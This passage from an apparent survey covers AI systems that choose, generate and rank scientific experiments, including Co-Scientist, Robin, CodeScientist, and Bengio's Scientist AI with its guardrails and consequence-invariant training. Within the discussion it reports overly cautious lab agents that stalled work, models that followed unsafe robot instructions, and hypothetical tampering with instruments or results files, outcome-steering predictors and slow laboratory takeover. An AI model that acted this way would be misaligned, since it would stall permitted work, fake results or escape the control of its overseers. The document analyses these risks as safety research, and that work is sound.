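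A new hypothesis can still change which experiment the program runs, even if the list stays the same. Suppose the enzyme laboratory adds a third hypothesis, that a spoiled reagent hid the activity, and gives it a probability of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. The expected information gain from repeating the activity test with fresh reagent then rises from zero to 0.72 bits. But adding the hypothesis that the cells make the protein and destroy it within minutes would help little if every listed experiment examined the cells hours later.

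The check also finds an error only when a prediction fails. Adam's growth tests matched its mistaken hypothesis about the gene BCY1, so a predictive check would have missed the mistake. Murphy scores the program on its predictions for new experiments, not on whether it finds the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can predict similar results. That is reasonable for forecasting a patient's blood sugar, but less so for learning what a gene does.

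Letting a model add hypotheses after it has seen the data creates another difficulty, because the model also proposes the range of values that each parameter may take. Murphy warns that a narrow range around values that already fit can make a hypothesis look better supported than it is. Testing the new hypothesis only on later experiments would avoid this but would require more measurements.

*Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (2026) describes a similar system that chooses its experiments by expected information gain. The paper reports separately how often, in tests, the program finds the exact form of a law and how often it finds a more general formula that includes the law as a special case. The distinction is useful because a formula with unnecessary parts, like Murphy's winning equation, can predict well without being the simplest explanation.

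### Adding procedures and equipment

*Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to extend what a laboratory can physically do. The system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, starts with a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and details of its equipment. It builds a simulation of the room and works out which operations the goal requires. If the laboratory can't yet perform one, the system writes the missing software and practises the movements in the simulation. With a person's approval, it then tries them on the real robot, using cameras and force sensors to correct its movements.

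Calling the language model at every step was too slow for chemistry, so the system saves a successful procedure as an ordinary program that the robot can run without the model. The model takes over again only under conditions the program doesn't allow for. The robot can reuse an operation it learned for one experiment in others.

In the main demonstration, the system made tiny light-emitting crystals of cadmium sulphide. The experiment combined four amounts of a stabilising chemical, three amounts of a sulphur source and four levels of acidity, giving 48 recipes on a 96-well plate. The system wrote 236 commands for a pipetting robot and tested them in a simulator. It then added a digital fingerprint to the file so that the control software would reject an altered version. A robot arm moved the plate between the pipetting robot, a sealing machine and an instrument that measured the light.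 People requested the chemistry and approved the plan, and the system worked out how to run it.

Two other demonstrations come closer to adding an instrument. In the first, the system learned to load plates into a chemical analyser designed for manual use. A robot arm had to release a spring-loaded lock, pull out a drawer and place the plate to within a millimetre. The analyser was already in the laboratory, but the robot could not use it before. In the second, the system detected that a device for stirring and illuminating samples had no suitable holder for its vials. It designed one, 3D-printed it and had a robot arm install it. The arm then put a vial in the holder, and the device stirred it successfully.

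Hypotheses, experiments and instruments have different effects on what a scorer can choose. For example, the enzyme laboratory's combinatorial list has 960 experiments, but they all end in the activity test.

| What the laboratory adds | Example | Experiments on the list |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothesis | The reagent was spoiled | 960, with new scores |
| New experiments of the same kind | A ninth additive | 1,080 |
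| An instrument or measurement | Equipment for the antibody test | 1,920, including the antibody test |

Only the new measurement lets the laboratory look for the protein itself. It also adds the most to what a reviewer has to consider, because the laboratory can combine it with every growth condition already on the list.

Even so, the demonstrations add less than the name "self-building" might suggest. All the physical ones began with existing equipment. In simulation only, the system designed layouts, moved racks between workstations and sent samples across a building. It enabled the robot to use an analyser that people already used, but did not create a new kind of measurement in King's sense.

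A robot can also learn to handle equipment without adding to the experiments it can choose from. *Embodied Science Agents* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that used Bayesian optimisation to search more than 200 million possible conditions for cleaning dyed water. After 15 rounds, the treated water let through 99.7 percent of the light, up from 82 percent. The robot also learned to cope with instruments in different positions, which made the same experiments easier to run.

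Adding physical abilities weakens the protection a fixed list provides. In the dye campaign, a reviewer could consider 28 wells once and know that the agent could not add to them. In a self-building laboratory, an approval can have longer-lasting effects because a saved operation becomes part of later experiments. Someone who approves a robot's use of a drawer, for example, may not consider everything another experiment could put in it.

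Bai and colleagues use several safeguards, including limits on the robot's speed and an automatic stop if its sensors detect unexpected contact. The simulation checks for collisions only with objects it represents, and these checks do not cover chemical hazards. Bai and colleagues also warn against relying on the model to refuse unsafe instructions, citing tests on real robots in which GPT-6 Astra and other models followed such instructions.

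Human supervision was necessary but difficult. The agents ran code too quickly for people to inspect everything as it happened. Some acted on assumptions they should have checked, while others were so cautious that work stopped. People also had to settle repeated disagreements between agents. On a machine for light-driven chemistry, the cameras could not show how far to lower a needle into a vial, so an operator helped find the right depth. Some devices failed without sending an error message, so the agent could not tell whether an operation had worked.

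### Entries that leave choices open

A list can also be longer than it appears if its entries are vague. The entry "Grow the cells cooler, then test activity" doesn't give a temperature or a time. If whoever carries it out can choose among six temperatures and four harvest times, the entry stands for 24 experiments. After the scorer picks the entry, a technician or another program decides which of the 24 to run.

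Arxidin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Informative Actions*, measured how much this can matter in simulated machine-learning research. Each of 30 problems concerned a model with six components, any of which might explain an improvement. An experiment removes one or more components and repeats the training between two and 12 times. There are 63 ways to choose the components and 11 possible numbers of repeats, which gives 693 experiments. The cost is

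C = 1 + 0.6 × (components removed) + 0.35 × (repeats)

and each problem has a budget of 4, 6 or 8 units.

A language model then chose what to do and gave instructions that varied in completeness. If it gave only the name of an action, such as a scan of the components, a fixed rule could match the name to any of four experiments. Three of these repeated the training twice and removed one, two or four components, which used 2.3, 2.9 or 4.1 units of the budget respectively. The fourth removed one component, repeated the training four times and used 3 units. With a budget of 4 units, the same instruction could therefore stay within the budget or exceed it, depending on which experiment the rule selected.

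Arxidin and colleagues scored each experiment by dividing its expected information gain by its cost, counting unaffordable experiments as zero, and averaging over the possible readings. The table gives each result as a percentage of the best affordable experiment's score. The two columns show results for DeepSeek and Qwen3.8-27B, both at low reasoning effort.

| What the model specified | DeepSeek | Qwen3.8-27B |
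|---|---|---|
| Only the name of the action | 13.4 | 13.4 |
| The component to investigate | 25.4 | 25.0 |
| The components to remove and the number of repeats | 76.9 | 53.3 |

In the first row, both models score exactly the same because the same rule fills in the details, so the choice can pass completely to the executor. A better rule would have raised both scores, so the gap between the first and last rows partly reflects the weakness of the executor's rule. The study also estimated the value of the experiments without running them. The difference between the models in the last row is still informative, because it appears only when they have to design the experiment themselves.

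Scores depended on whether the details of the design reached the executor in a form it would follow. When DeepSeek gave a longer explanation that discussed the design, its score stayed at 13.4 percent because the software read only the action's name. A complete design on a single line scored 77.9 percent.

Vague entries also make a list harder to check for safety. Suppose a reviewer approves 20 entries that each allow four different experiments, for a total of 80. If each experiment independently has a 0.001 probability of being harmful, and a hostile system both picks the entry and fills in the details, the chance of harm is 7.7 percent, compared with 2 percent if each entry allowed only one experiment. A reviewer who considers only the most sensible version of each entry would therefore underestimate the risk.

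When a list entry specifies every detail of an experiment, the executor has nothing left to choose, and whoever writes the entry has more control. In the simulated problems, the language model had that control because it supplied the design. In the dye campaign, people kept more of it by approving the method and injection volume along with the wells, so the software already had both settings when the agent requested a well.

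## Systems that write the list and leave the choice to people

In the dye campaign, people fixed the list of 28 wells and the agent chose among them. In other research systems, a language model writes the candidates and people decide which ones to test. The model can suggest options that chemists would leave off a list out of habit. But people can choose only from what the model shows them, and it has often discarded most of its candidates by then.

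Three systems work this way: Google's Co-Scientist; Robin, from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse; and CodeScientist, from the Allen Institute for AI. Nature published papers on the first two on the same day in May 2026. Nature Asia reports that both teams intend a scientist always to be involved.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia drugs

A scientist gives Co-Scientist a research goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 2.0 develops hypotheses. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) explain that one agent writes hypotheses after searching the literature and simulating debates between experts. Another reviews them and discards any that look wrong, unoriginal or unsafe. Its first review uses no web search, so it discards some hypotheses based only on the model's memory, which is unreliable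 for judging novelty. When the researchers gave the reviewing agent ideas from published papers, it rated their novelty at 6.1 out of 10 without a search and 2.4 with one.

The surviving hypotheses enter a tournament. A ranking agent compares them two at a time and names a winner. A further agent writes new versions of the leaders, which then have to compete as well. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating, as chess players do, which starts at 1,200, rises with each win and falls with each defeat. The standard Elo formula for the chance that hypothesis A beats hypothesis B is

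P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64 percent chance of winning. The ratings carry some information: on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, answers with higher ratings were correct more often, and the top-rated answer was correct 78 percent of the time. A new research idea has no answer key, so a high rating there shows only that the model preferred it.

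To look for new uses of existing drugs, people gave Co-Scientist a list of 2,300 approved drugs and 34 types of cancer, or 78,200 possible pairs. The model scored 40,696 pairs from 1 to 5 and gave 1,778 of them a 4 or a 5. Software then kept only the pairs for which a public database gave at least a 99 percent probability that the cancer's cells need the gene the drug acts on. These two steps removed more than 95 percent of the scored pairs before an oncologist saw any. The database filter was deliberately simple, and Gottweis and colleagues note that it did not exclude genes that nearly all cells need. A drug that acts against such a gene may also kill healthy cells.

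For acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer, oncologists received a list of the 30 top-ranked drugs and chose five to test. Three of the five reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Some evidence already supported these drugs, and doctors had tried one, binimetinib, with limited success in patients whose leukaemia had resisted earlier treatment.

The next, harder request was for drugs that nobody had proposed for this leukaemia and that had no laboratory evidence. The system received neither the database scores nor expert advice. Experts then picked three drugs from the ranked list, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. In one line of leukaemia cells, it halved survival at 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 for a line of non-cancerous cells. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to work there would harm the non-cancerous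 cells first. The reported results for the two failed drugs come from the line that needed 1,750 nanomolar of KIRA6, so those drugs might still work in more sensitive cells.

The tests included no drugs drawn at random from the same list, and none that oncologists had picked without the system. The results, three successes out of five and one out of three, therefore don't show how much the ranking and the oncologists each contributed. A random comparison like Armstrong and O'Rourke's would help here too.

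Co-Scientist also proposed seven combinations of two or three drugs. Five showed consistent synergy in one leukaemia line, meaning that the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. Three showed it in another line, and two in both. An expert spent less than an hour writing the request and about three hours choosing from the results. This saves a lot of time, but an expert with three hours probably reads the top of a ranking much more closely than the rest.

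### Robin and a treatment for blindness

The system Robin starts with only the name of a disease. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a laboratory test for drugs that could act on it. A second language model compared the ten in pairs, and Robin adopted the winner. The winning idea was to help a layer of cells next to the retina engulf and clear away debris, a process called phagocytosis.

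This ranking probably mattered more than any later one because it determined what the laboratory would measure, a decision people had made for Adam and Eve. It eliminated nine other mechanisms, and every drug that might have acted on them, before Robin had named any drugs.

Robin then reviewed about 400 papers and proposed 30 existing drugs. Thirty drugs form 435 pairs, of which the judging model compared 300 at random. To turn the verdicts into a ranking, Robin gives each drug a strength s, chosen to fit the formula

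P(drug i beats drug j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

This is the Elo formula in another form, with s equal to 10^(R/400).

The judge agreed fairly well with human experts. On average, about seven of its top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, whereas two random sets of ten from 30 would share about three. Some of this agreement is by design, because another model wrote the judge's instructions from experts' comparisons. When given the same pair again, the judge repeated its answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the experts. Neither figure measures whether the higher-ranked drugs work better.

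In the first round, Ghareeb and colleagues tested the top five candidates. People had the final say, but in effect they followed the ranking and decided only how far down the list to go. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) give the number as ten in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*. Ghareeb and colleagues' materials list contains 20 treatments, which fits ten in each of the two rounds. People did change the experiment itself. Robin had suggested fragments of light-sensing cells as the debris, but the laboratory used fluorescent beads because they were available.

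One of the first drugs, Y-27632, which blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, increased phagocytosis. Robin used the results to write a second list, from which the laboratory tested ten drugs. The best was ripasudil, another Rho kinase blocker, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. Robin's analysis put the increase in phagocytosis at 7.5-fold, but a human analysis put it at 1.75-fold. Both found an increase, so ripasudil remains a reasonable candidate, but the size of its effect is unclear. The laboratory also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632, so the comparison does not show which drug is more potent.

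Researchers had already suggested Rho kinase blockers for other eye diseases, including the "wet" form of macular degeneration, and one paper in Robin's own search had shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in these cells. Robin's contribution was to connect that result with the dry form of the disease. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White of FutureHouse responds to people who called the discovery obvious in retrospect by saying that patients would benefit either way. The team did not claim that the discovery matched "move 37", a famously surprising move by a Go-playing program.

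In a 2026 update, Rodriques and colleagues report supporting results in human retinal stem cells and describe a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. Neither drug has yet been shown to help a patient with the disease, and such treatments still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to Nature Asia.

### CodeScientist's 2,000 ideas

CodeScientist studies AI agents in simulated environments, so it can run its own experiments by writing code. Jansen, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) gave it 57 recent papers and ten examples of working code. The system drew two papers at random 200 times, each time prompting a language model to combine, extend or challenge their ideas. This produced about 2,000 ideas.

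The code examples were meant to keep the ideas practical, since nearly all the ideas in early trials had been too complex or too vague for the system to carry out. Although the model wrote the list, it built its experiments from examples that people had selected.

An expert looked through a varied sample of the ideas until they had found 50 that seemed feasible and different enough from one another. The expert added a brief comment to each, such as a suggestion for a better measurement. The system then attempted each idea five times, at an average of about $4 per attempt, and 41 percent of the 250 attempts ran to completion.

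The model filtered the ideas after the experiments had been run. It flagged an idea for human inspection if at least one of the five attempts gave an interesting result, and 19 of the 50 ideas qualified. This standard is lenient, because if each attempt independently had a 5 percent chance of looking interesting by luck, 23 percent of worthless ideas would pass. The detailed evaluation covers only the 19, so it cannot show whether any of the other 31 produced a sound result.

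Three outside researchers read the papers that the system had written about the 19 findings. A majority accepted 13 as at least minimally sound and new. One of the study's authors then examined the code and repeated the experiments with more data, which eliminated another seven. In one of these, an agent appeared to do better because it checked its map of the environment, but in the code it never used the map and picked its actions at random.

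Six findings survived. One is that a language model's confidence in its predictions about a simulated environment is a poor guide to their accuracy. Jansen and colleagues call the six findings incremental and do not know whether testing more ideas would produce anything more important.

The expert's selection probably helped. In a pilot without human input, two of 100 ideas led to findings that passed the internal check, compared with six of the 50 that the expert chose. When the group reran the 50 without the expert's comments, four of the six findings appeared again. This suggests that picking the ideas helped more than commenting on them, but the numbers are small and the system's results vary from run to run.

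The table compares where people and models narrowed each list.

| | Co-Scientist, first leukaemia test | Robin, first round | CodeScientist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting material from people | A goal and a list of drugs | The name of a disease | 57 papers and ten code examples |
| Model's narrowing before people chose | Review, scores and a tournament | One mechanism out of ten, then a ranking | None after writing the ideas |
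| Candidates open to people | 30 drugs | 30 drugs | A sample of about 2,000 ideas |
| People's choice | Five | The top five or ten | 50 |
| Model's narrowing after the experiments | None | None | 19 ideas flagged |
| Outcome | Three active drugs | One drug for follow-up | Six findings |

### Whether the ideas are new

Jansen and colleagues found that most of CodeScientist's ideas were close variations on one another, such as applying a different method to a different benchmark. Software that measured similarity missed many duplicates, so the expert had to remove them by hand. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) had reported the same problem earlier in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, where a language model wrote 4,000 ideas on a topic and only about 200 were distinct.

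Reviewers in that study, who judged the ideas one at a time without knowing where each came from, rated the model's as more novel than those of experienced researchers, though perhaps slightly less feasible. Ideas can be both novel and alike, because a model may write one original proposal and then 19 versions of it. Such a list would disappoint someone who needs 20 different experiments, even if its best idea is impressive.

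The model's ideas lost their advantage when researchers executed them. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same three researchers recruited 43 others to carry out randomly assigned ideas, some from the model and some from people. Each recruit spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. Reviewers' scores fell significantly more for the model's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas ended up scoring higher on many measures. The model's ideas came from a 2024 system and all the ideas concerned research on language models, so current systems may do better and results in other fields may differ.

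Co-Scientist's evaluation gives only weak evidence on this question. Experts ranked its proposals against those of three other AI models for 11 research goals. Its average rank of 2.36 was the best of the four, but a random ordering would give each model an average of 2.5. Co-Scientist's hypotheses also eventually outscored the experts' own best guesses in the tournament, but only by the system's own ratings.

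### What control of the agenda is worth

Duplicates and gaps can be unintentional, but a proposer could gain much more by writing the list deliberately. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) shows this with a classic model from political economy. Officials propose a level of public spending, and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a fixed default level. Voters who consider the default far too low will accept a budget well above the one they want.

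Suppose the options are points on a line. The chooser prefers points closer to 0, and the default is 4. The chooser will accept any proposal no further from 0 than the default, which means anything from −4 to 4 if we assume the chooser accepts ties. A proposer who prefers low values therefore offers −4 and gets it. The chooser makes the final decision, but the result is as far from 0 as it would have been without a proposal.

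If the chooser can add an option at 1, they will reject anything further from 0, so the proposer can get only −1. The chooser's loss falls from 4 to 1, even though nobody picks the option at 1. In general, the outcome is as far from 0 as the best alternative the chooser has without the proposer.

A longer list from the same proposer would not help, because a list of 100 options could consist of −4 and 99 points further away. If the chooser instead wrote a list of −1, 0 and 1, and the other party picked from it, the worst possible outcome would be −1. In this example, writing a list of three options protects the chooser better than picking from a list of 100.

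The scientist in the enzyme laboratory could face a similar problem. If the only alternative is to repeat the activity test, which yields no information, any informative proposal is an improvement. If the scientist has already thought of growing the cells at a lower temperature, a proposal must yield at least 0.28 bits to match that idea, and if they have thought of the antibody test, it must yield at least 1 bit.

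This model assumes the worst case, in which the proposer's aims oppose the chooser's and the proposer knows exactly what the chooser will accept. There is no reason to think that Co-Scientist, Robin or CodeScientist has such aims. The model is useful because it shows that keeping some human-written candidates is a safeguard whatever the proposer's aims.

Co-Scientist lets scientists enter their own hypotheses in its tournament, which may also improve the list. By the system's own ratings, hypotheses it developed from experts' guesses eventually overtook those it wrote alone. But the model also judges the tournament, so it could rank a scientist's idea too low for anyone to see. The option at 1 protects the chooser only if it stays available whatever the proposer does. A laboratory that wants this protection should keep a few of its own candidates outside the ranking.

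### Setting a threshold in advance

The chooser in the example accepts −4 because the default, 4, is no better. A chooser who could commit in advance to rejecting anything further than 1 from 0 would get −1 without thinking of another option. This commitment is hard to keep, because if the proposer offers −2 anyway, accepting it is better than falling back on 4.

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) calculates how much such a commitment can achieve. In the paper's main model, an agent examines n candidates, drawn independently from the same distribution, and proposes one. The chooser sees only the proposed candidate and what it is worth to them, then accepts or rejects it. Rejection is worth 0 to both sides, and the agent never prefers it to acceptance.

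The chooser accepts a proposal if its value is above a threshold θ, the median value of the best of n draws. For some distributions, the rule must also accept a value equal to θ. The chooser's expected value is then at least half of M, whatever the agent prefers, where M is the average value the chooser would get by picking the best of the n candidates directly.

The reason is easiest to see when values vary continuously. There is an even chance that at least one candidate is above θ. The agent then has an acceptable proposal to make, so the threshold itself contributes θ/2 to the chooser's average. For the rest, take any one candidate. At least half the time, none of the others is above θ, so if this candidate is, the agent has to propose it. The chooser therefore receives, on average, at least half of the amount by which the best candidate exceeds θ, and that amount averages at least M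 − θ. Adding the two parts gives

expected value ≥ θ/2 + (M − θ)/2 = M/2

Suppose each candidate's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the agent examines 20 candidates. The best of the 20 averages 95.2. If the chooser accepted everything, an agent with opposite preferences would propose the worst, which averages 4.8. Under the median rule, the chooser accepts only candidates worth at least 96.6. Half the searches then produce nothing acceptable. Counting those as 0, the average is at least 48.3, because the other half produce a candidate worth at least 96.6.

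A threshold of 80 would do much better in this case. Only about 1 percent of searches would fail, and the average would be at least 79. But the median rule's guarantee holds for any distribution, including one in which nearly all the value comes from a few rare candidates. If the agent's preferences are unrelated to the chooser's, another threshold guarantees about 63 percent of M.

Kleinberg and Kleinberg also consider a known list of options, any of which may prove infeasible. The agent pays to investigate them and proposes one that works. A suitable rule again guarantees half of what the chooser could achieve alone, but it must account for each option's cost and chance of working. *Delegated Stochastic Probing* (2020) extends the approach to a wider class of searches.

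These assumptions are hard to meet in a laboratory that uses a language model. To set the threshold, the chooser has to know the distribution of values and how many independent candidates the agent examined. If the model writes near-duplicates, the length of the list overstates the number of independent candidates. If the 20 candidates in the example were four versions each of five ideas, the chance that any exceeded 96.6 would fall from 50 to 16 percent. The threshold would be too high for five ideas, and the chooser would get about 16 on average, which is less than the promised half of the 83 that the best of five ideas averages.

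The chooser also has to know what a proposal is worth before accepting it, which is realistic in some fields. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate takes almost no resources, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. An oncologist who reads a case for testing a drug can judge the argument but doesn't yet know what the drug will do to the cells. A strict threshold would then favour persuasive proposals, which may not be the ones that work.

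## Scientist AI, a non-agentic design that generates its own experiments

While an acceptance threshold protects people from a proposer that has its own preferences, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build a proposer without any. In February 2025, he and his colleagues put forward a research plan for Scientist AI, a system that would write experiments and leave people to run them.

### Theories, predictions and the research cycle

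The design has two main parts. A *world model* takes in observations and generates cause-and-effect theories that could explain them. It gives more weight to theories that are shorter and predict the data better. Every extra bit of description halves a theory's starting weight, so a theory that needs ten more bits than another starts out 1,024 times less likely. An *inference machine* takes a question and a possible answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right by averaging over the theories according to their weights.

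In the enzyme laboratory, the world model might generate the scientist's two explanations and perhaps one the scientist had missed, such as a spoiled reagent. If the two original explanations each have a probability of one half, the inference machine would estimate a 0.5 chance that growing the cells cooler gives a positive result, the average of 0.8 under one explanation and 0.2 under the other.

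No computer can average over every possible theory, so a neural network would approximate the average. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried these methods only in particular fields, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

Research then proceeds in a cycle. The world model evaluates the theories against the data, and the system samples an experiment that should help distinguish between the theories. People perform or simulate the experiment and add the result to the data. A scorer could instead choose each experiment from a human-written list, but Bengio and colleagues want a generator because they consider it impractical to enumerate the possible experiments. A ten-step protocol with 50 possible operations at each step has about 98 quadrillion versions.

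### Training on imagined results

Scoring even one experiment takes many calculations, because the program has to consider every theory and every possible result. The plan is therefore to train an *information-gain estimator* first. This is a neural network that reads the description of an experiment and predicts its expected information gain directly. Scientist AI makes the training examples itself:

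1. An exploratory version of the generator writes an experiment.
2. The world model draws a relevant theory, with probability equal to the theory's weight.
3. The inference machine draws a result, assuming that the theory is true and that the laboratory ran the experiment.

The estimator then learns to predict the logarithm of a ratio,

log₂ [ p(y | e, h) / p(y | e) ]

where e is the experiment, h the theory and y the result. The ratio shows how much more likely the result is under this theory than it is on average.

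Experiment B grows the cells cooler. If the world model draws the theory that the protein misfolds, a positive result has probability 0.8, compared with 0.5 overall, so its value is log₂(0.8/0.5), or 0.68. The value of a negative result is log₂(0.2/0.5), or −1.32. Weighted by their probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, these values average 0.28 bits, the same expected information gain as before. The other theory gives the same average. A network that minimises its squared error over many such examples learns to predict this average.

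The examples need no laboratory work, but they repeat any mistake in the world model, such as leaving out the spoiled reagent. Correcting such a mistake requires a real experiment.

### Sampling in proportion to a reward

Once the estimator works, its scores can train the generator. Bengio and colleagues would use a *GFlowNet*, short for generative flow network, which is a model trained to produce objects with probability proportional to a reward:

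P(e) = R(e) / Σ R(e′)

The sum runs over every object the model could produce, and a GFlowNet never computes it directly. It builds each object in steps and learns how much reward lies beyond each possible step. In the simplest case, where each object can be built in only one way, it takes each step with probability proportional to the total reward of the finished objects that step can lead to.

Suppose the enzyme laboratory's generator can write seven experiments. One is the antibody test, worth 1 bit of information, and the other six grow the cells at different low temperatures, each worth 0.28 bits. A rule that picks the experiment with the highest information gain always chooses the antibody test. A GFlowNet that uses information gain as its reward first chooses between antibody and temperature, with probabilities proportional to the total reward of each group. The six temperature experiments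 have a total reward of 1.68, so it picks the antibody test only 37 percent of the time. Many similar experiments of moderate value can therefore make a GFlowNet less likely to choose the best one.

The plan requires only that an experiment's probability increase with its information gain, so a laboratory could adjust how strongly the sampler favors informative experiments. If the reward is the square of the gain, the antibody test's share rises to 68 percent, and with the fourth power it exceeds 96 percent. Higher powers bring the sampler closer to always choosing the experiment with the largest gain.

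Sampling supplies more varied experiments for a batch than always choosing the highest-scoring experiment, and it depends less on any single score. If the estimator badly overrates one protocol, a maximiser proposes that protocol every time until someone corrects the error, whereas a sampler also proposes others.

Unlike a quantilizer, a GFlowNet has no cap on how much more likely it can make an action. Suppose that one protocol in a million gives 1 bit of information and the rest are nonsense that gives none. The GFlowNet then makes each informative protocol a million times more likely than a uniform random draw would. If some of those protocols are dangerous, it raises their probability by the same factor.

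### Tampering and the guardrail

A reward for reducing uncertainty could lead a system to become certain in the wrong way. If the laboratory wants to know whether a flask will contain active enzyme next month, for example, the system could settle the question by sterilising the flask. It might also interfere with an instrument or with the files that hold the results. Bengio and colleagues would exclude such tampering from the scope of the experiment. They would also pose the question about a hypothetical world that the AI's own computations do not affect, so that its plans cannot include altering its own code.

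The formula for information gain offers some protection, because a protocol that writes "positive" into the results file whatever happens in the flask produces the same entry under every theory and so gives zero bits. But this works only if the inference machine correctly models what the protocol does. The instruction to exclude tampering has the same weakness, because something has to decide which protocols count as tampering. For example, recalibrating a sensor before a measurement is usually good practice, but it could also force a particular reading.

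For other kinds of harm, the design uses a *guardrail*, which estimates the harm of a proposed action and blocks it above a threshold. Scientist AI would run this check itself. Its world model generates plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and its inference machine estimates the probability that the action would violate at least one of them. If a rule forbids "hazardous waste" and it is unclear whether the term covers a certain solvent, the estimate includes the interpretation that covers it. The guardrail should also reject questions with contradictory or extremely improbable premises, because the probability of an answer is undefined when its premise is impossible.

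*The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the non-profit organisation that now develops the design, gives the example of a user asking whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The system estimates a 55 percent chance that it would, then a 30 percent chance that releasing this figure would cause harm, so it returns no prediction.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* states the rule more precisely. The guardrail compares the probability of harm with and without the release,

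Δ = logit p(harm | release) − logit p(harm | withhold)

where logit p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). It withholds the output if Δ reaches a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.69, which corresponds to a doubling of the odds, the rule would stop an output that raised the risk from 0.1 to 0.2 percent but allow one that raised it from 40 to 55 percent. A laboratory would probably want a limit on the total risk as well.

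The comparison also assumes that doing nothing is the safe option, which is true of most experiments before they start but may not be halfway through a reaction that needs cooling.

### Training without regard to consequences

Even a system that only predicts may have a reason to influence events. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil and wants to forecast the team's World Cup results. The footballer can be right by predicting a loss and then playing badly. A predictor rewarded in training for forecasts that came true after they were released might likewise learn to influence the outcomes.

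The 2026 paper's solution is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no part of the training process may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or is likely to happen, when people use its answers. The data are fixed before training starts, and the only aim is to match the probabilities that those data support. The predictor may still learn to forecast the effects of its own answers. People can add any such effects they later observe to the data for a future training run, as ordinary observations.

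The paper also gives a formal version of the idea, based on symmetry. For example, a marker on a number line moves one step left or right at a time. The predictor states the probability of a step to the right, and within certain limits, that statement sets the true probability. Any forecast within those limits is therefore accurate, so accuracy alone would not prevent the predictor from steering the marker to +5. But the situation is the same if left and right are swapped. A consequence-invariant predictor must respect this symmetry, so if it exerts a pull at +3, it must exert an equal and opposite pull at −3. It can't steer the marker to +5 from every position. It could still steer the marker to 0, which doesn't move when left and right are swapped, so the protection depends on which symmetries the situation has.

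As a second measure, software would label each record before training as either an established fact, such as a measurement or a proof, or a statement that somebody made. "The company said its product is safe" would then count as evidence about what the company said, and the predictor would have to estimate whether the product is safe. This is meant to let the predictor learn from human writing without imitating the goals and deceptions in it. The paper sets out requirements for this labelling but no finished method.

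Any agency the system needs goes into the *scaffold*, the surrounding code that queries the predictor and selects what to release or do. Its choices must follow explicit criteria that people can audit. The complete system may therefore be an agent even though the predictor is not. When the podcast host Rob Wiblin suggested to Bengio that the design was more compatible with agency than people had appreciated, Bengio agreed and said he could have explained this better.

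It is less clear where the experiment generator belongs. Training rewards it for experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty once somebody runs them, so its reward depends on a predicted consequence of its output. Under a strict reading of the 2026 rule, the generator can't be part of the predictor and has to be in the scaffold. The criterion, information gain, would then be explicit, but not how the trained network generates experiments to meet it.

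### What the safety argument leaves uncovered

The paper's main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too far even with the guardrail in place:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

The paper groups randomly initialised predictors by how well they fit the training objective, and R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof is short, but showing that R and C are small is hard. Nobody can compute either directly in practice, so the paper argues from the structure of the problem that both are small.

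The paper argues that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot gradually harms 100 users, which requires the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each user. If each error occurred in 1 percent of predictions and the errors were independent, the share of predictions with all 10,000 errors would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The paper offers this only to give a sense of scale, since real errors are unlikely to be independent.

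In a laboratory, far fewer errors can be enough to cause harm. If a single protocol can release a toxic gas, the guardrail needs to be wrong only once, and on the same assumption 1 percent of predictors make that error. The theorem would still hold, but its limit would be too high to reassure anyone. According to the paper, the theorem concerns harms that are unlikely to result from a single mistaken prediction, so it fits a slow takeover of a laboratory better than an explosion in one.

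Several other risks are outside its scope:

- Honest mistakes that result from too little data or computing power, including hazards that the data do not reveal.
- Misuse by people, and inputs designed to trick the system.
- Data or starting assumptions that someone has chosen to steer the results.
- Agents that people build on top of the predictor, and groups of predictors that interact.

Small risks may also accumulate. Suppose each of 50 experiments raises the logarithm of the odds of harm by 0.1, just within the limit for a single experiment. If the increases add up, the odds rise 148-fold, and a risk of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1.5 percent. The paper suggests dividing a total risk budget among the releases but leaves the details to future work.

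### A human-written list in place of the generator

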